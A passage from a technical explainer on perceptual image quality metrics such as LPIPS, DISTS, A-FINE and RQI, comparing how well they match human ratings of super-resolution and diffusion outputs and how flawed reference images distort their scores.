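3. At each position it subtracts the output's vector from the reference's, multiplies each channel's difference by a weight, and adds up the squares.
4. It averages these sums over all positions in a layer and then adds up the layers.

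In symbols,

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{i,j}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij})\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat y^{\,l}_{ij}$ and $\hat y^{\,l}_{0,ij}$ are the normalised vectors of the reference and the output at row $i$ and column $j$ of layer $l$, which has $H_l$ rows and $W_l$ columns. The vector $w_l$ holds the channel weights, and $\odot$ means multiplication channel by channel.

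LPIPS normalises the features at each position, so it compares their mix and ignores their overall strength. Suppose a layer has two channels, both with weight 1, and the reference has the values (3, 4) at some position, which normalise to (0.6, 0.8). An output with (6, 8) there normalises to the same vector, so its distance is zero even though both responses are twice as strong. An output with (4, 3) normalises to (0.8, 0.6), which gives a squared distance of 0.08. Like SSIM, LPIPS compares each position with the same position in the reference. But each value in a deep layer summarises a fairly large area, so moving a blade of grass by one pixel may barely change it.

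### Fitting the weights to human choices

The channel weights come from a dataset called BAPPS. Zhang and colleagues showed online workers a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two altered copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. The workers gave about 484,000 answers, taking about three seconds for each. On such small patches, people judge blur and texture more than the meaning of the scene. For the training part, the researchers altered patches with noise, blur, shifts, colour changes and JPEG compression, and with 96 small networks varied at random to produce typical network artefacts.

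In the standard version of LPIPS, the network stays as it was and training changes only the channel weights, 1,152 of them for AlexNet. A small extra network $\mathcal G$ takes the distances $d_0$ and $d_1$ of the two copies and outputs a probability between 0 and 1 for the human choice $h$, which is 0 for one copy and 1 for the other. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=-h\log\mathcal G(d_0,d_1)-(1-h)\log\big(1-\mathcal G(d_0,d_1)\big)$$

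This loss is large when $\mathcal G$ gives a low probability to the copy that people chose. If two people disagreed about a pair, the target is 0.5. After each training step, the program sets any negative weight to zero, because a bigger difference in a feature should never reduce the distance between two patches. About half of the weights on AlexNet's features ended at zero, including 80% of those in the earliest layer and 28% of those in the last. The fitted metric therefore leaves out most of the simplest features.

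Zhang and colleagues then tested LPIPS on the outputs of real algorithms, which had not been used in the fitting. A metric's score was the share of human votes it agreed with. If four out of five people chose one copy, a metric that preferred the same copy scored 80%. People don't score 100% either, because they disagree with each other. On super-resolution outputs, one person agreed with another 73.4% of the time. Squared error scored 64.7%, SSIM 65.1% and the AlexNet version of LPIPS 71.5%, so LPIPS closed most of the gap between squared error and people.

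Most of this improvement came from features that the network had learned while recognising objects, and very little came from the human judgements. Without any fitting to those judgements, AlexNet scored 71.7% on the same outputs. Over all six test sets, fitting raised its score only from 68.9% to 69.8%, and a network with random weights got 64.3%. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that in pairs where learned features and SSIM disagreed, learned features seemed more sensitive to blur. Blur was the error that PSNR and SSIM penalised too lightly, so LPIPS looked like the right correction.

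### How DISTS separates texture from structure

LPIPS can still disagree with people about images of grass. *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares a photograph of grass with a JPEG-damaged copy and with a different patch of the same grass. People found the different patch better than the damaged copy. The damaged copy scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS because its blades of grass were in roughly the same places as in the original photograph.

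DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) uses two comparisons borrowed from SSIM, but applies them to whole feature maps of VGG instead of small windows of pixels. For one feature map, let $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ be its averages over the whole reference and the whole output, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ its variances, and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance. The texture and structure terms are

$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1},\qquad s=\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

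and the distance is

$$D=1-\sum_k(\alpha_k\,l_k+\beta_k\,s_k)$$

where $k$ runs over all the feature maps and the positive weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ add up to 1. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ do the same job as in SSIM.

The texture term contains only averages, so it does not depend on where in the picture a feature occurs. Ding and colleagues checked whether averages are enough to describe a texture. They adjusted random noise until its 1,475 averages, one per feature map, matched those of a texture photograph. The result looked like another sample of the same material.

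In the example of the one-pixel stripes, the original and shifted stripes have the same average on a feature map that responds to vertical edges, so the texture term is 1. The grey rectangle has no edges, so its average and its texture term are both close to zero. The structure term is still lower for the shifted stripes wherever a map is fine enough to reflect the shift, so the weights determine which of the two outputs scores better.

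Ding and colleagues chose the weights both to match human ratings and to minimise the distance between two patches of the same texture. They took the ratings from KADID-10k, a dataset of 81 photographs damaged in 25 ways at five levels of severity. They also added the image itself as an extra set of feature maps, so that two different images can never have a distance of zero.

In a test of DISTS, ten people ranked 15 versions of each of ten textures by similarity to the original. The versions were damaged copies, synthetic imitations and other crops of the same photograph. The rank correlation with the human rankings was 0.910 for DISTS, 0.392 for LPIPS and 0.307 for SSIM. On the super-resolution outputs in BAPPS, where the arrangement of the content matters more, DISTS agreed with 71.0% of the votes and the VGG version of LPIPS with 70.5%, although DISTS had not trained on BAPPS. DISTS tolerates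 rearranged textures because its texture term can't detect that pebbles are in the wrong places. That is harmless for gravel, but DISTS has to rely on its structure term to detect misplaced letters on a sign.

### PIPAL and the outputs of GANs

By 2020, GAN-based models were producing sharp detail that didn't match the original, and older test sets contained little of it. To fill the gap, *PIPAL* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020) collected 29,000 images, consisting of 116 altered versions of each of 250 reference patches, which measured 288 by 288 pixels. The alterations included 19 kinds of GAN output. People made 1.13 million choices about which of two versions was more similar to the original.

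The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Elo system from chess. Every version starts with 1,400 points. If two versions have $R_A$ and $R_B$ points, the expected probability that a person picks A is

$$P_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

and if A wins, it gains $16(1-P_A)$ points, which B loses. A version with 1,500 points has a 36% chance against one with 1,600. If it wins, it gains about 10 points, and if it loses, it gives up about 6. After many comparisons the points settle down and serve as opinion scores.

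The table shows the rank correlation between these scores and four metrics, for two groups of super-resolution outputs.

| Metric | Regression-based models | GAN-based models |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.546 | 0.284 |
| SSIM | 0.690 | 0.339 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.678 | 0.488 |
| DISTS | 0.773 | 0.553 |

All four metrics did worse on GAN outputs, but LPIPS and DISTS held up better than PSNR and SSIM. LPIPS was also good at ranking whole models. Gu and colleagues published average scores for twelve super-resolution models from 2013 to 2019, and ranking the models by those averages gives a rank correlation with human scores of 0.82 for LPIPS and -0.58 for PSNR. They concluded that LPIPS and PieAPP, another learned metric, suited GAN-based models better than the usual measures. That conclusion was reasonable in 2020, and it helps explain why LPIPS became a standard column in results tables.

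*PIPAL* also describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues took an output of the GAN-based model ESRGAN and changed its pixels step by step to improve a chosen metric while keeping PSNR constant. The images with the best possible LPIPS and DISTS had serious visible artefacts. A metric can therefore agree fairly well with people on existing outputs and still give excellent scores to bad images that no model has produced yet.

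Gu and colleagues suspected that small displacements caused part of the trouble with GAN outputs. People hardly notice when an edge or a piece of dense texture is slightly out of place, but most metrics need the two images to line up. LPIPS is sensitive to shifts because of the steps in its network that shrink the feature maps. When the researchers replaced those steps with versions that blur before shrinking, the correlation on GAN outputs rose from 0.486 to 0.514. This modest gain suggests that misalignment was only part of the problem. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (Gu, Cai and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the study, went further with a network that compares each feature with a small neighbourhood in the other image.

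### Ratings of diffusion outputs

DISRQAD, released in October 2026, repeated this kind of test with current generators. Kukuzei and colleagues began with 10,036 detailed, clean photographs. They shrank each one by factors of two and four, in four ways: plain resizing, or resizing combined with blur, noise or JPEG compression. Ten diffusion models (including a few closely related flow models) and four other models then enlarged the results, producing more than a million outputs. To cover many kinds of artefact, the researchers grouped similar outputs and took one from each group, selecting 10,000 from the diffusion models and 4,000 from the others.

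They computed 51 standard metric configurations and compared them with the mean opinion scores. The median rank correlation was 0.65 for non-diffusion outputs and 0.27 for diffusion outputs. If scores and ratings jointly follow a normal distribution, a metric with a correlation of 0.65 puts about 73% of pairs in the same order as the ratings, and one with a correlation of 0.27 does so for about 59%. Guessing would give 50%.

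| Metric | Needs a reference | Non-diffusion outputs | Diffusion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | yes | 0.630 | 0.257 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | yes | 0.723 | 0.282 |
| LPIPS (VGG) | yes | 0.763 | 0.300 |
| DISTS | yes | 0.751 | 0.232 |
| TOPIQ-FR | yes | 0.811 | 0.397 |
| Q-Align | no | 0.813 | 0.415 |
| Q-ReAlign-pro | no | 0.760 | 0.431 |

TOPIQ-FR, a newer network-based metric, was the best full-reference metric on both non-diffusion and diffusion outputs. Among no-reference metrics, Q-Align was best on non-diffusion outputs and Q-ReAlign-pro on diffusion outputs. Both are vision-language models (networks that process images and text together) adapted to rate quality. DISTS clearly beat PSNR on non-diffusion outputs but fell slightly behind it on diffusion outputs. LPIPS's lead over PSNR shrank from about 0.1 to a few hundredths.

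The raters never saw the originals, so they could rate an output highly even if it differed from its reference. This puts full-reference metrics at a disadvantage, but it can't explain the whole drop. The raters hadn't seen the originals of the non-diffusion outputs either, and TOPIQ-FR still reached 0.811 on those. Q-Align, which doesn't use a reference, lost about as much as TOPIQ-FR did.

The drop doesn't come from mixing ten different generators, either. Kukuzei and colleagues also computed the correlations for each model separately, and with both TOPIQ-FR and PSNR, every diffusion-based model had a lower correlation than every non-diffusion model. For TOPIQ-FR, the correlations ranged from 0.665 to 0.715 on the four non-diffusion models and from 0.152 (DiT4SR) to 0.587 (ResShift) on the ten diffusion-based ones. For PSNR, they ranged from 0.500 to 0.631 on the non-diffusion models and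 from 0.183 to 0.412 on the diffusion-based ones.

A more serious alternative explanation is that diffusion outputs span a narrower range of quality. If most of them look about equally good, any metric will have trouble ordering them. Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration*, measured this effect on PIPAL by splitting the human scores into five bands and computing each metric's correlation with them inside each band. LPIPS correlated at 0.612 over the whole dataset, but between -0.034 and 0.325 within the bands. DISTS correlated at 0.585 overall and between 0.159 and 0.310 within the bands.

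Some of that loss occurs because restricting the data to a narrow band lowers almost any correlation. The correlation need not fall to zero, though. DeQA-Score, another metric built on a vision-language model, had a correlation of 0.747 overall and between 0.350 and 0.676 within the bands. Part of the drop in DISRQAD may have the same cause. The cause matters little to someone choosing between two good models, since their outputs are likely to fall in the same narrow band.

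### Ranking models on the same picture

The user study by Su and colleagues comes closer to that choice. It used 312 source images from five standard test sets and compared two GAN-based models (Real-ESRGAN and BSRGAN), two transformer-based models (SwinIR and HAT) and three diffusion-based models (StableSR, SeeSR and PASD). At least 15 people judged each pair of versions on a calibrated monitor in a dark room. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the viewers' preferences, calculated within each picture and then averaged.

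| Metric | DIV2K | RealSR | DRealSR | Set5 and Set14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | -0.079 | -0.116 | -0.355 | -0.204 |
| SSIM | -0.348 | -0.220 | -0.354 | -0.321 |
| LPIPS | 0.415 | 0.008 | -0.141 | 0.282 |
| DISTS | 0.610 | 0.048 | -0.102 | 0.403 |
| NIQE | 0.516 | 0.263 | 0.240 | 0.578 |

Small differences between the columns mean little, because each picture contributes the ranking of only a few versions, and Set5 and Set14 together have just 19 pictures. But PSNR and SSIM correlate negatively with viewers' rankings on every test set, so choosing a model by either metric would usually mean choosing one that viewers liked less.

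LPIPS and DISTS are clearly better on DIV2K but close to useless on RealSR and DRealSR. The model with the best LPIPS was the viewers' favourite on 41% of the DIV2K pictures but only 4% of the DRealSR pictures, compared with the 14% expected from a random pick. Su and colleagues suggest that the originals in RealSR are of rather low quality, so resembling them does not make a picture much better, and that the very large images in DRealSR make comparison harder. Validating LPIPS on DIV2K alone would not have revealed these failures.

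Yu and colleagues report that LPIPS gave GAN-based models better scores than diffusion-based ones on SRIQA-Bench, although people judged the diffusion outputs to be better. The benchmark contains outputs from ten models for each of 100 pictures. LPIPS had been useful for telling smooth regression outputs from sharp GAN outputs, but they say it responds mainly to the presence of fine detail and can't measure whether the detail makes sense, for example whether a face has plausible anatomy.

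### Why the sign of the PSNR correlation differs

PSNR has a correlation of 0.257 with ratings of diffusion outputs in DISRQAD, but its correlation is negative on all of Su and colleagues' test sets. The results differ partly because the DISRQAD figure pools outputs from different scenes. A made-up example with two scenes and two models shows how pooling can reverse the sign of a correlation.

| Output | PSNR | Average rating |
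|---|---|---|
| Sky, smooth model | 34 dB | 4.0 |
| Sky, generative model | 32 dB | 4.4 |
| Hedge, smooth model | 24 dB | 2.1 |
| Hedge, generative model | 22 dB | 3.0 |

In each scene, the model with the higher PSNR has the lower rating, so the correlation within a scene is -1. When all four outputs are ranked together, each is one place away from its correct rank and the correlation is 0.6. The sky is easy to restore and the hedge is hard, and this difference hides the reversed order of the models. The 0.6 correlation correctly describes how well PSNR predicts which pictures turned out well, but not how well it predicts which model is better.

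The correlation changes sign in this way on PIPAL as well as on SRIQA-Bench. Sheng and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.422 over all PIPAL images, while the averages of the twelve models give a correlation of -0.58.

In DISRQAD, the pooled correlation between PSNR and human ratings of diffusion outputs is 0.257. Part of this correlation arises because enlarging a picture four times gives a worse result than enlarging it twice, both by PSNR and by eye. Holding the enlargement factor constant lowers the correlation to 0.204 for a factor of two and 0.147 for a factor of four. Holding the type of damage constant changes it very little, giving correlations between 0.234 and 0.274. Differences between scenes probably account for some of the rest. The correlations for single generators are consistent with this, because they are all positive and compare one model's outputs with each other,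 mostly on different pictures.

The mix of models matters as well. Kukuzei and colleagues kept diffusion outputs apart from the others, so their figure never depends on comparing a smooth output with a textured one. Su and colleagues made that comparison on every picture, and it is the one where PSNR is most misleading. The twelve models in PIPAL show how strong this effect can be. Each of the four GAN-based models had a lower PSNR than any of the other eight and a higher human score. Among those eight, PSNR and human scores had a positive correlation of about 0.40. (Among the four GAN-based models it was negative again, though four models are too few to show much.)

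NIQE, which uses no reference, shows the effect in the opposite direction. Its correlation is positive on all of Su and colleagues' test sets, but -0.077 on the diffusion outputs in DISRQAD. In PIPAL, its correlation was about 0.70 across the twelve models' averages but 0.016 among individual GAN outputs. NIQE seems to separate sharp outputs from blurred ones but to help little in choosing among sharp ones.

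The studies also asked people different questions. Kukuzei and colleagues' raters saw no second version beside the output, so they may have accepted mild blur as normal for the photograph. The blur would have been obvious next to a sharper version, which probably makes PSNR look worse in side-by-side studies. But the question can't be the main reason for the change of sign. Gu and colleagues asked about similarity to the original, which ought to favour PSNR, and its ranking of the twelve models still correlated negatively with the human ranking.

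### What a validation covers

How well LPIPS agreed with human ratings depended on the test set from the beginning. On TID2013, an older collection of photographs with artificial damage such as noise and compression, Ding and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.670 for LPIPS and 0.687 for PSNR. *PerceptNet* (2019) reports that networks trained on BAPPS did poorly on three older datasets of human ratings, including TID2013, and that networks trained on older ratings did poorly on BAPPS. Zhang and colleagues had found a smaller effect of this kind in their own study. Retraining the whole of AlexNet, instead of only the channel weights, raised its agreement with people from 78.7% to 80.6% on the kinds of damage it had trained on, but lowered it from 65.3% to 64.3% on the outputs of real algorithms.

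How well a metric correlates with human ratings depends on the errors in the images being rated, for learned metrics as much as for SSIM. Su and colleagues measured average within-picture correlations on BSD-SR and QADS, two datasets that predate diffusion-based super-resolution. The correlations were 0.901 and 0.832 for LPIPS, and 0.947 and 0.887 for DISTS. On SRIQA-Bench, the same versions of the metrics had correlations of 0.466 for LPIPS and 0.547 for DISTS.

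The likely reason is that older errors such as blur, noise and ringing (false ripples next to edges) both move an image further from its reference and make it look worse, so almost any reasonable distance from the reference will agree with the ratings. A diffusion-based model can draw a convincing hedge with every leaf in a different place from the reference. The distance then depends largely on how much detail the small input left undetermined, which has little to do with how good the hedge looks. Comparing features instead of pixels reduces the penalty for the misplaced leaves, and the texture term in DISTS reduces it further. But neither metric was fitted to the faults that remain in such images, like a face with slightly wrong anatomy or fur that turns into grass.

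Metrics can be retrained on newer images. Kukuzei and colleagues retrained ten metrics on SRIQA-Bench, where half the models are diffusion-based, and tested them on DISRQAD. On diffusion outputs, the AlexNet version of LPIPS rose from 0.282 to 0.294, while the VGG version fell from 0.300 to 0.267. The best result came from a no-reference model that they had shrunk and trained first on general quality ratings, then on super-resolution. It scored 0.496 on diffusion outputs and 0.729 on other outputs.

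Retraining can also make a metric worse on images it already judged well. After retraining, TOPIQ-FR improved from 0.397 to 0.436 on diffusion outputs but dropped from 0.811 to 0.694 on non-diffusion ones. Comparing an older regression-based model with a new diffusion-based one requires a metric that works on both. The retrained metrics also became much worse at judging images unrelated to super-resolution.

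## When the output is better than the reference

Retraining a full-reference metric usually doesn't remove the assumption that the reference is perfect. An exact copy of the reference gets the best possible PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS, so any measured difference from it can only worsen an output's score, even if the difference is an improvement. In one example from Su and colleagues, the original photograph has vague details. LPIPS gives a better score to HAT's similarly vague output, although people preferred another model's output.

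Cameras have imperfect lenses and sensors, so almost no original is flawless. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* that many references in the standard quality datasets are substandard, and that generative models can now produce pictures that look better than the originals. Assuming that the reference is perfect did less harm when models were weaker, because their blurred outputs were worse than even mediocre originals.

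### Distance from a flawed reference

Suppose the reference carries faint sensor noise with a standard deviation of 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. A model that returned the same scene without noise would have a mean squared error of 25 and a PSNR of about 34.2 decibels. A model that left half of the noise in every pixel would have an error of 6.25 and a PSNR of about 40.2 decibels, so the noisier output would score 6 decibels higher.

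Chen and colleagues describe the general problem with a geometric picture. They treat each image as a point in a space where the distance $d$ between two points says how different the images look. One point, $P$, is the perfect image of the scene, and the quality of any image $y$ is its distance from $P$, written here as $q(y)=d(y,P)$, so that a lower value is better. A full-reference metric measures the distance from the reference $R$ instead. By the triangle inequality,

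$$q(R)-q(y)\le d(R,y)$$

The left side is the amount by which the output improves on the reference. An output can't improve by that much without lying at least that far from the reference, so a bigger improvement forces a bigger penalty. (The inequality also holds if many images of the scene are perfect and $q$ is the distance to the nearest one.)

The table gives an example in two dimensions, where the first coordinate is the amount of noise and the second is the amount of blur. The perfect image is at (0, 0), and the reference is slightly noisy.

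| Image | Position | Distance from the perfect image | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Cleaned output | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Slightly noisier output | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Much noisier output | (3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Blurred output | (0, 3) | 3 | 3.6 |

The metric ranks both noisier outputs above the cleaned one. The outputs in the last two rows are equally bad, but the noisy one scores much better because it shares the reference's fault. A flawed reference can therefore distort a comparison between two models even if neither model's output is better than the reference.

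### How often people prefer the output

To collect examples of such improvements, Chen and colleagues built a dataset called DiffIQA. They took 2,840 photographs from image collections, the internet, phones and cameras, and cut them into 29,868 pieces of 512 by 512 pixels. They adapted the diffusion-based model PASD to enhance ordinary photographs and used it to make six versions of each piece, 179,208 in all. If every version had been an improvement, some of the 240 raters' judgements would have been easy, so the researchers varied the settings at random and slightly damaged some of the inputs before enhancing them.

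Three people judged each pair of an original and a new version, shown side by side in random order. Each said which was better or that the two were similar. Raters preferred the new version in 40.9% of the 537,624 judgements, preferred the original in 43.2% and found the two similar in 15.9%.

The 41% shows that people often prefer a generated version to a real photograph. It does not estimate how often a super-resolution model beats its reference, because it depends on the settings that Chen and colleagues chose. Their enhancer also started from the full-size original or a slightly damaged copy, which is much easier than enlarging a small picture.

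The raters were told to mark a version down for deformed or fake details that harmed its fidelity. They could do this with garbled lettering, which looks wrong on its own. But if the random order hid which picture was the original, they could not tell a plausible invented window from a real one. Some of the versions they called better probably contain invented details like this.

In Su and colleagues' user study of super-resolution, viewers compared the originals with the outputs of seven models. The originals had the highest average score overall. Outputs beat them on only a small fraction of the DIV2K pictures but on more than half of those in Set5 and Set14, two small test sets from 2012. The test sets' age is only part of the explanation, since outputs also beat the originals fairly often in DRealSR, which dates from 2020. Each original was also up against seven outputs. If all eight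 versions had been equally good, an output would have come first 88% of the time, so a figure above half doesn't mean that a typical output was better than the original.

### What happens to PSNR and LPIPS

Chen and colleagues tested existing metrics on part of DiffIQA, separating outputs that were better than the reference from those that were worse. When the outputs were worse, PSNR agreed with people 92.1% of the time and LPIPS 94.7%. When the outputs were better, agreement fell to 18.2% and 23.7%, far below chance. VIF, a 2006 metric that allows for outputs better than their references, agreed with people only 20.0% of the time in these cases.

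Chen and colleagues don't say how they formed the pairs for this test. The pairs can't all have consisted of an output and its own reference, because PSNR always ranks the reference first and would have scored exactly 0% on the improvements and 100% on the rest. For training, they used a reference with two outputs of the same scene, so the test pairs were probably also two outputs compared against a reference. PSNR's low score would make sense if, for example, people had found one output better than the reference and the other about equal to it, since the equal one would usually be closer to the reference.

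Across both groups, PSNR was right 45.6% of the time and LPIPS 50.0%. These averages depend on the mix of pairs, and the figures imply that about 63% of the pairs came from the group with improved outputs. In a test set with excellent originals and weak models, both metrics would be right far more often.

### Repairing the reference

One response is to replace the flawed original with a better one. *Beyond the Ground Truth* (2025) runs the originals through a super-resolution model, OSEDiff, at three scales and uses the results to make enhanced references. It then reports PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS against both the old and the new references for models that remove blur and noise. Reporting both scores is sensible because the enhanced reference is partly generated. If OSEDiff turned a smudge into a leaf, a model that drew the same leaf would score better against the new reference.

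Engineers who monitor the delivery of images and video had already encountered flawed references. For example, a phone stores a photograph as a JPEG, and a website that compresses it again never has the uncompressed picture. Athar and Wang (2021), in *Degraded Reference Image Quality Assessment*, distinguish two scores for the final picture. The relative score compares it with the first JPEG, and the absolute score compares it with the pristine original. They estimate the absolute score from the relative score and a measure of the first JPEG's quality. If the original is unavailable at that point, a no-reference metric has to supply this measure.

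The separation also applies to generated images, but the test cases don't represent them. In all of Athar and Wang's databases, the second step added more noise or compression, so a large difference from the flawed copy meant further damage. When a generative model produces the output, a large difference may mean damage or repair, and a metric needs some way to distinguish the two.

### How A-FINE weighs fidelity against naturalness

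A-FINE, the metric that Chen and colleagues propose, makes this decision by judging the naturalness of both images. For a reference $x$ and an output $y$, the score is

$$D(x,y)=F(x,y)+\lambda(x,y)\,N(y),\qquad \lambda(x,y)=e^{k(N(x)-N(y))}$$

A lower score is better for all the terms. $F$ measures fidelity by comparing the texture and structure of feature maps, as DISTS does, but with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. $N$ is a no-reference score of how natural the image is, which a small network computes from the averages and variances of the same features. The number $k$, which is learned in training, determines how fast the weight $\lambda$ changes.

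With $k=1$, suppose the reference is clearly more natural than the output, with $N(x)=-1$ and $N(y)=1$. The difference is -2, so the weight is about 0.14. The naturalness term adds only 0.14 to the score, which depends mostly on fidelity, as in an ordinary full-reference metric. If the output is more natural, with $N(x)=1$ and $N(y)=-1$, the difference is +2 and the weight is about 7.4, so the term lowers the score by 7.4.

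In IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.afine_arch*, a public implementation, $F$ and $N$ can each range only from -2 to 2. Under these limits, an exact copy of the unnatural reference in the second case would score no lower than $-2+1=-1$. The more natural output would score at most $2-7.4=-5.4$, even with the worst possible fidelity, and so beat the copy. No output can beat an exact copy under PSNR or LPIPS. With these values, a natural-looking picture of something else could also beat the reference.

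As another side effect, the exponential weight can add less to the score of a less natural output. If $k=1$ and $N(x)=0$, an output with $N(y)=1$ has 0.37 added to its score, but one with $N(y)=2$ has only 0.27 added, because its weight is so much smaller. The formula therefore depends on the fidelity term to identify the worse output.

Chen and colleagues trained A-FINE on DiffIQA, TID2013, KADID-10k and PIPAL, and tested it on pictures held out of training. They also retrained older metrics on the same four datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each metric ordered correctly.

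| Metric | TID2013, KADID-10k and PIPAL | DiffIQA, outputs better than reference | DiffIQA, outputs worse than reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 72.2 | 18.2 | 92.1 |
| LPIPS | 75.4 | 23.7 | 94.7 |
| LPIPS, retrained | 73.6 | 35.4 | 91.6 |
| TOPIQ-FR | 85.1 | 22.1 | 95.1 |
| TOPIQ-FR, retrained | 80.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| A-FINE | 83.6 | 78.5 | 82.3 |

Retraining barely helped LPIPS judge outputs that were better than the reference. LPIPS measures distance from the reference, so the reference always gets the best score, whatever weights it learns. TOPIQ-FR's scoring is less constrained, and it learned to recognise improvements but became much worse at recognising damage. A-FINE recognised improvements about as well and lost less accuracy elsewhere, though it was still worse than plain PSNR when the outputs were worse than the reference. Chen and colleagues list this tradeoff between judging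 damaged and enhanced images as an open problem.

### A test on super-resolution models

DiffIQA contains the outputs of a single enhancer, so Chen and colleagues built a separate benchmark, SRIQA-Bench, with ten super-resolution models, two regression-based and eight generative. They damaged 100 photographs to make the small inputs and enlarged each one with all ten models. Including the original, each picture had eleven versions, which made 55 pairs, and at least ten people judged each pair.

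The raters saw the original between the two versions. If one version was clearly more faithful to the original, they had to choose it. Otherwise, they had to choose the better-looking one. This rule should favour metrics that compare an output with its reference. The table shows how often several metrics agreed with the raters.

| Metric | Regression-based models | Generative models | All |
|---|---|---|---|
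| PSNR | 80.7% | 41.7% | 34.7% |
| LPIPS | 82.0% | 63.9% | 65.8% |
| DISTS | 83.3% | 66.6% | 72.4% |
| TOPIQ-FR, retrained | 78.3% | 73.0% | 77.7% |
| A-FINE | 83.3% | 78.9% | 82.4% |

Reversing all of PSNR's choices would have given 65.3% accuracy, almost the same as LPIPS. PSNR's overall accuracy is lower than its accuracy on either group of models because the overall figure includes pairs with one output from each group. The percentages suggest that Chen and colleagues counted the original as one of the versions in every column. If so, PSNR agreed with the raters on only about 10% of the mixed pairs, compared with about 90% for A-FINE. Counting the original would also raise PSNR's accuracy on the regression-based models, because PSNR always ranks the original first and the original usually does look better than their outputs.

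A-FINE's advantage here doesn't come mainly from training on enhanced images. When Chen and colleagues left DiffIQA out of training, accuracy on SRIQA-Bench fell only from 82.4% to 78.7%, still above every other metric in the table. Replacing CLIP with the older network VGG lowered accuracy to 79.8%. The weighting of the two terms probably also contributes, but the comparison with other metrics doesn't isolate its effect, because those metrics also use different networks.

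### Training on signed differences

Su and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no new ratings. Existing quality datasets contain many damaged versions of each picture, each with a human score. Researchers normally train a full-reference metric by pairing each version with the pristine original. For the Relative Quality Index (RQI), Su and colleagues let any version serve as the reference for any other. The network learns to predict the difference $q_i-q_j$, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the human scores of versions $i$ and $j$.

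If two versions of a picture score 4.2 and 3.5, the target is 0.7 when the better one is the output and -0.7 when it is the reference. The training data therefore contains as many improvements over the reference as losses. It also contains far more pairs, because PIPAL's 116 versions of each picture make 13,340 ordered pairs with each other but only 116 with the original. In many of these pairs, the two versions differ only slightly in quality, as the outputs of good models do.

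The training minimises the Huber loss. With $e$ for the difference between the prediction and the target, it is

$$L=\begin{cases}\tfrac12e^2 & \text{if } |e|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta\left(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\right) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The training loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly for errors above the threshold $\delta$, so a few badly predicted pairs can't dominate the training. To score a model, a program passes the model's output and the true original to the network, always in that order. A higher score is better, and a positive score means the network rates the output above the original.

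Su and colleagues trained three networks on each of three datasets, once in the usual way and once with signed differences, and compared them with viewers' judgements from their user study. Signed training raised the within-picture rank correlation in 32 of 36 comparisons. The average gain was about 0.08 on DIV2K and 0.15 on DRealSR. Outputs beat the originals more often on DRealSR, so one would expect a larger gain there if signed training helps with flawed references.

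The best combination was the network MANIQA trained on PIPAL. Its correlations with the viewers' rankings were as follows.

| Test set | MANIQA, usual training | MANIQA, signed training (RQI) | A-FINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIV2K | 0.624 | 0.744 | 0.581 |
| RealSR | 0.470 | 0.504 | 0.449 |
| DRealSR | 0.372 | 0.529 | 0.484 |
| Set5 and Set14 | 0.544 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

RQI beats A-FINE on all four test sets, but Su and colleagues chose this combination after seeing how all nine combinations did on those same sets, which favours it somewhat. On SRIQA-Bench, A-FINE scores 0.778 and RQI 0.733. Each metric beats the other on data from the team that designed it, and the differences between them are small compared with their lead over LPIPS.

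A signed score can also be used to train super-resolution models, since it keeps rising as the output improves on the original. Su and colleagues retrained SeeSR with RQI as an extra term in its loss. On DIV2K, its PSNR rose from 22.96 to 23.39 decibels, and DeQA-Score, a no-reference metric, rose from 4.11 to 4.15. With another model, PiSA-SR, DeQA-Score rose but PSNR fell. They supported these results with metrics and sample pictures but no new user study, so it is uncertain whether people would notice the improvement.

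### Diffusion outputs with good references

A-FINE's advantage is much smaller in DISRQAD, where Kukuzei and colleagues found that its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.787 on non-diffusion outputs and 0.310 on diffusion outputs. On the latter, it was only slightly better than PSNR and worse than TOPIQ-FR, which does not treat flawed references differently. They did not test RQI.

The results differ from SRIQA-Bench's partly because the two studies were designed differently. Kukuzei and colleagues pooled outputs from different scenes, and Su and colleagues calculate that doing the same on SRIQA-Bench lowers A-FINE's correlation from 0.778 to 0.574. The DISRQAD raters also never saw the originals. Because the source photographs were clean, A-FINE probably had fewer flawed references to correct for.

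But A-FINE's naturalness term is a more likely reason for its poor ordering of the diffusion outputs, which good references don't explain. Kukuzei and colleagues also tested a no-reference version of A-FINE, presumably this term alone, and its correlation was 0.623 on non-diffusion outputs and -0.001 on diffusion outputs. If an output and its reference look about equally natural, the weight $\lambda$ is close to 1 and the naturalness term counts in full. On diffusion outputs it would then add a number almost unrelated to what people think of the picture.

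Chen and colleagues say that A-FINE works when the reference is reasonably good, but that with a very poor one the fidelity term could seriously bias the score. The metric may therefore be least reliable for old or badly compressed photographs, which enhancement can improve most.

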